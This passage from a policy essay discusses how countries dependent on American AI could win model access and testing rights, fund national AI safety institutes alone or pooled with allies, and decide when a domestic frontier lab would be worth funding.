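Merchant argues that Australia can't build its way out of dependence on the United States, and should use what it has to get better terms. One asset is gallium, a metal used in making chips. She projects that Australia could supply 32 percent of the processed gallium produced outside China by about 2028, or 55 percent with a second plant. Another is land and energy for the data centres where American companies train their models. In Virginia, a new data centre can wait four to seven years for a grid connection.

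In return, Australia would ask for an exemption from American export controls on AI models and for access to the same models as American customers. The United States Studies Centre has also called for trusted allies to have priority access, and suggests that those allies' safety institutes help evaluate models when officials worry about weak safeguards.

A government that wants oversight would also have to bargain for testing rights. Merchant proposes that agreements with labs include a joint commitment to national security evaluations. A government could ask for more specific terms, such as ten working days to test each new model before release and access to a version without safeguards. This might add little to the oversight budget, since a country may want the mines and data centres for other reasons.

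Such a deal might not hold in a dispute. Merchant notes that the United States could suspend its technology agreement with Britain because the two countries had tied it to unrelated trade issues. If the United States broke its deal with Australia, Australia would have few ways to respond. Merchant rules out threatening to withhold Australian minerals, because their value to the United States depends on trust between the two countries. Hosting American data centres might not help either, since she sees no guarantee that Australian law would prevail over American orders to the companies that own them.

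Chatham House says a country that ties itself to a superpower should aim for "informed dependence", which means putting the terms in writing, understanding what it is giving up, watching the risks and keeping a way out. It also advises keeping enough technical skill at home to evaluate foreign systems, which makes an institute part of the strategy. Without one, a government could not tell whether its supplier had sent it a weaker version of a model than American customers receive.

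### An institute, alone or with allies

Grimm thinks institutes offer European governments one of the shortest routes to frontier AI, because their staff understand the models and deal directly with the companies. Germany announced its own AI Security Institute in June 2026, and Grimm wants it to copy AISI's good pay, fast hiring and freedom to recruit foreigners. He may be too optimistic about access, since AISI lost early access to some American models three months later. But an institute can still test any model that is on sale or free to download.

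Small countries could share the cost of an institute. AISI's budget is about 18 times that of Australia's institute, so 18 countries each paying what Australia pays now could fund a second AISI. It would employ about as many people as 18 separate institutes, but it would need only one hacking team and one set of test software, which would leave money for specialists in biology, fraud and many languages.

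Pooling oversight capacity across countries has drawbacks. Members might insist on a quota of jobs for their own citizens, a concern that has already complicated hiring at the EU's AI Office, and some would hesitate to share secret intelligence. Each country would still need its own law to act on the findings. Chatham House says that pooling works best among countries that face the same threats, trust one another and can enforce what they agree, and that small groups may find it easier than the whole EU would. It also recommends common purchasing standards, which would increase members' bargaining power. A group that bought models on the same terms could include testing rights in those terms.

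*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a more ambitious body, an international agency that would harmonise and monitor countries' own AI rules. The agency would not replace national testers, and it could do little about the strongest models unless the United States and China joined.

### When a lab would be worth having

An institute is a better use of money than a domestic lab when most of a country's AI is imported, when it has too few testers, or when the budget is in the millions or low billions. At least one of these is true of almost every country other than the United States and China.

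To improve oversight much, a domestic lab would have to be close to the frontier and domestically owned, and people in the country would have to use its models instead of imported ones. The government would also need an institute ready to hire people who left the lab. The United States has all of these except a well-funded civilian institute.

A government that decides to support a lab for other reasons can make oversight a condition of its funding. It could require the lab to lend engineers to the institute, open its training records and submit models for testing before release. A thousandth of Leicht's $500 billion would give the institute $125 million a year, more than AISI has now.

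The oversight case for a domestic lab would be much stronger if the United States permanently barred foreigners, including testers, from its best models. Regulators abroad would have less to oversee, because their hospitals could no longer import those models, but hostile states or criminals might still steal one. Testers could then use a domestic frontier model to see what such attackers could do, some months before open-weight models caught up. Defence ministries, more than AI regulators, would have to judge whether that warning is worth $500 billion.
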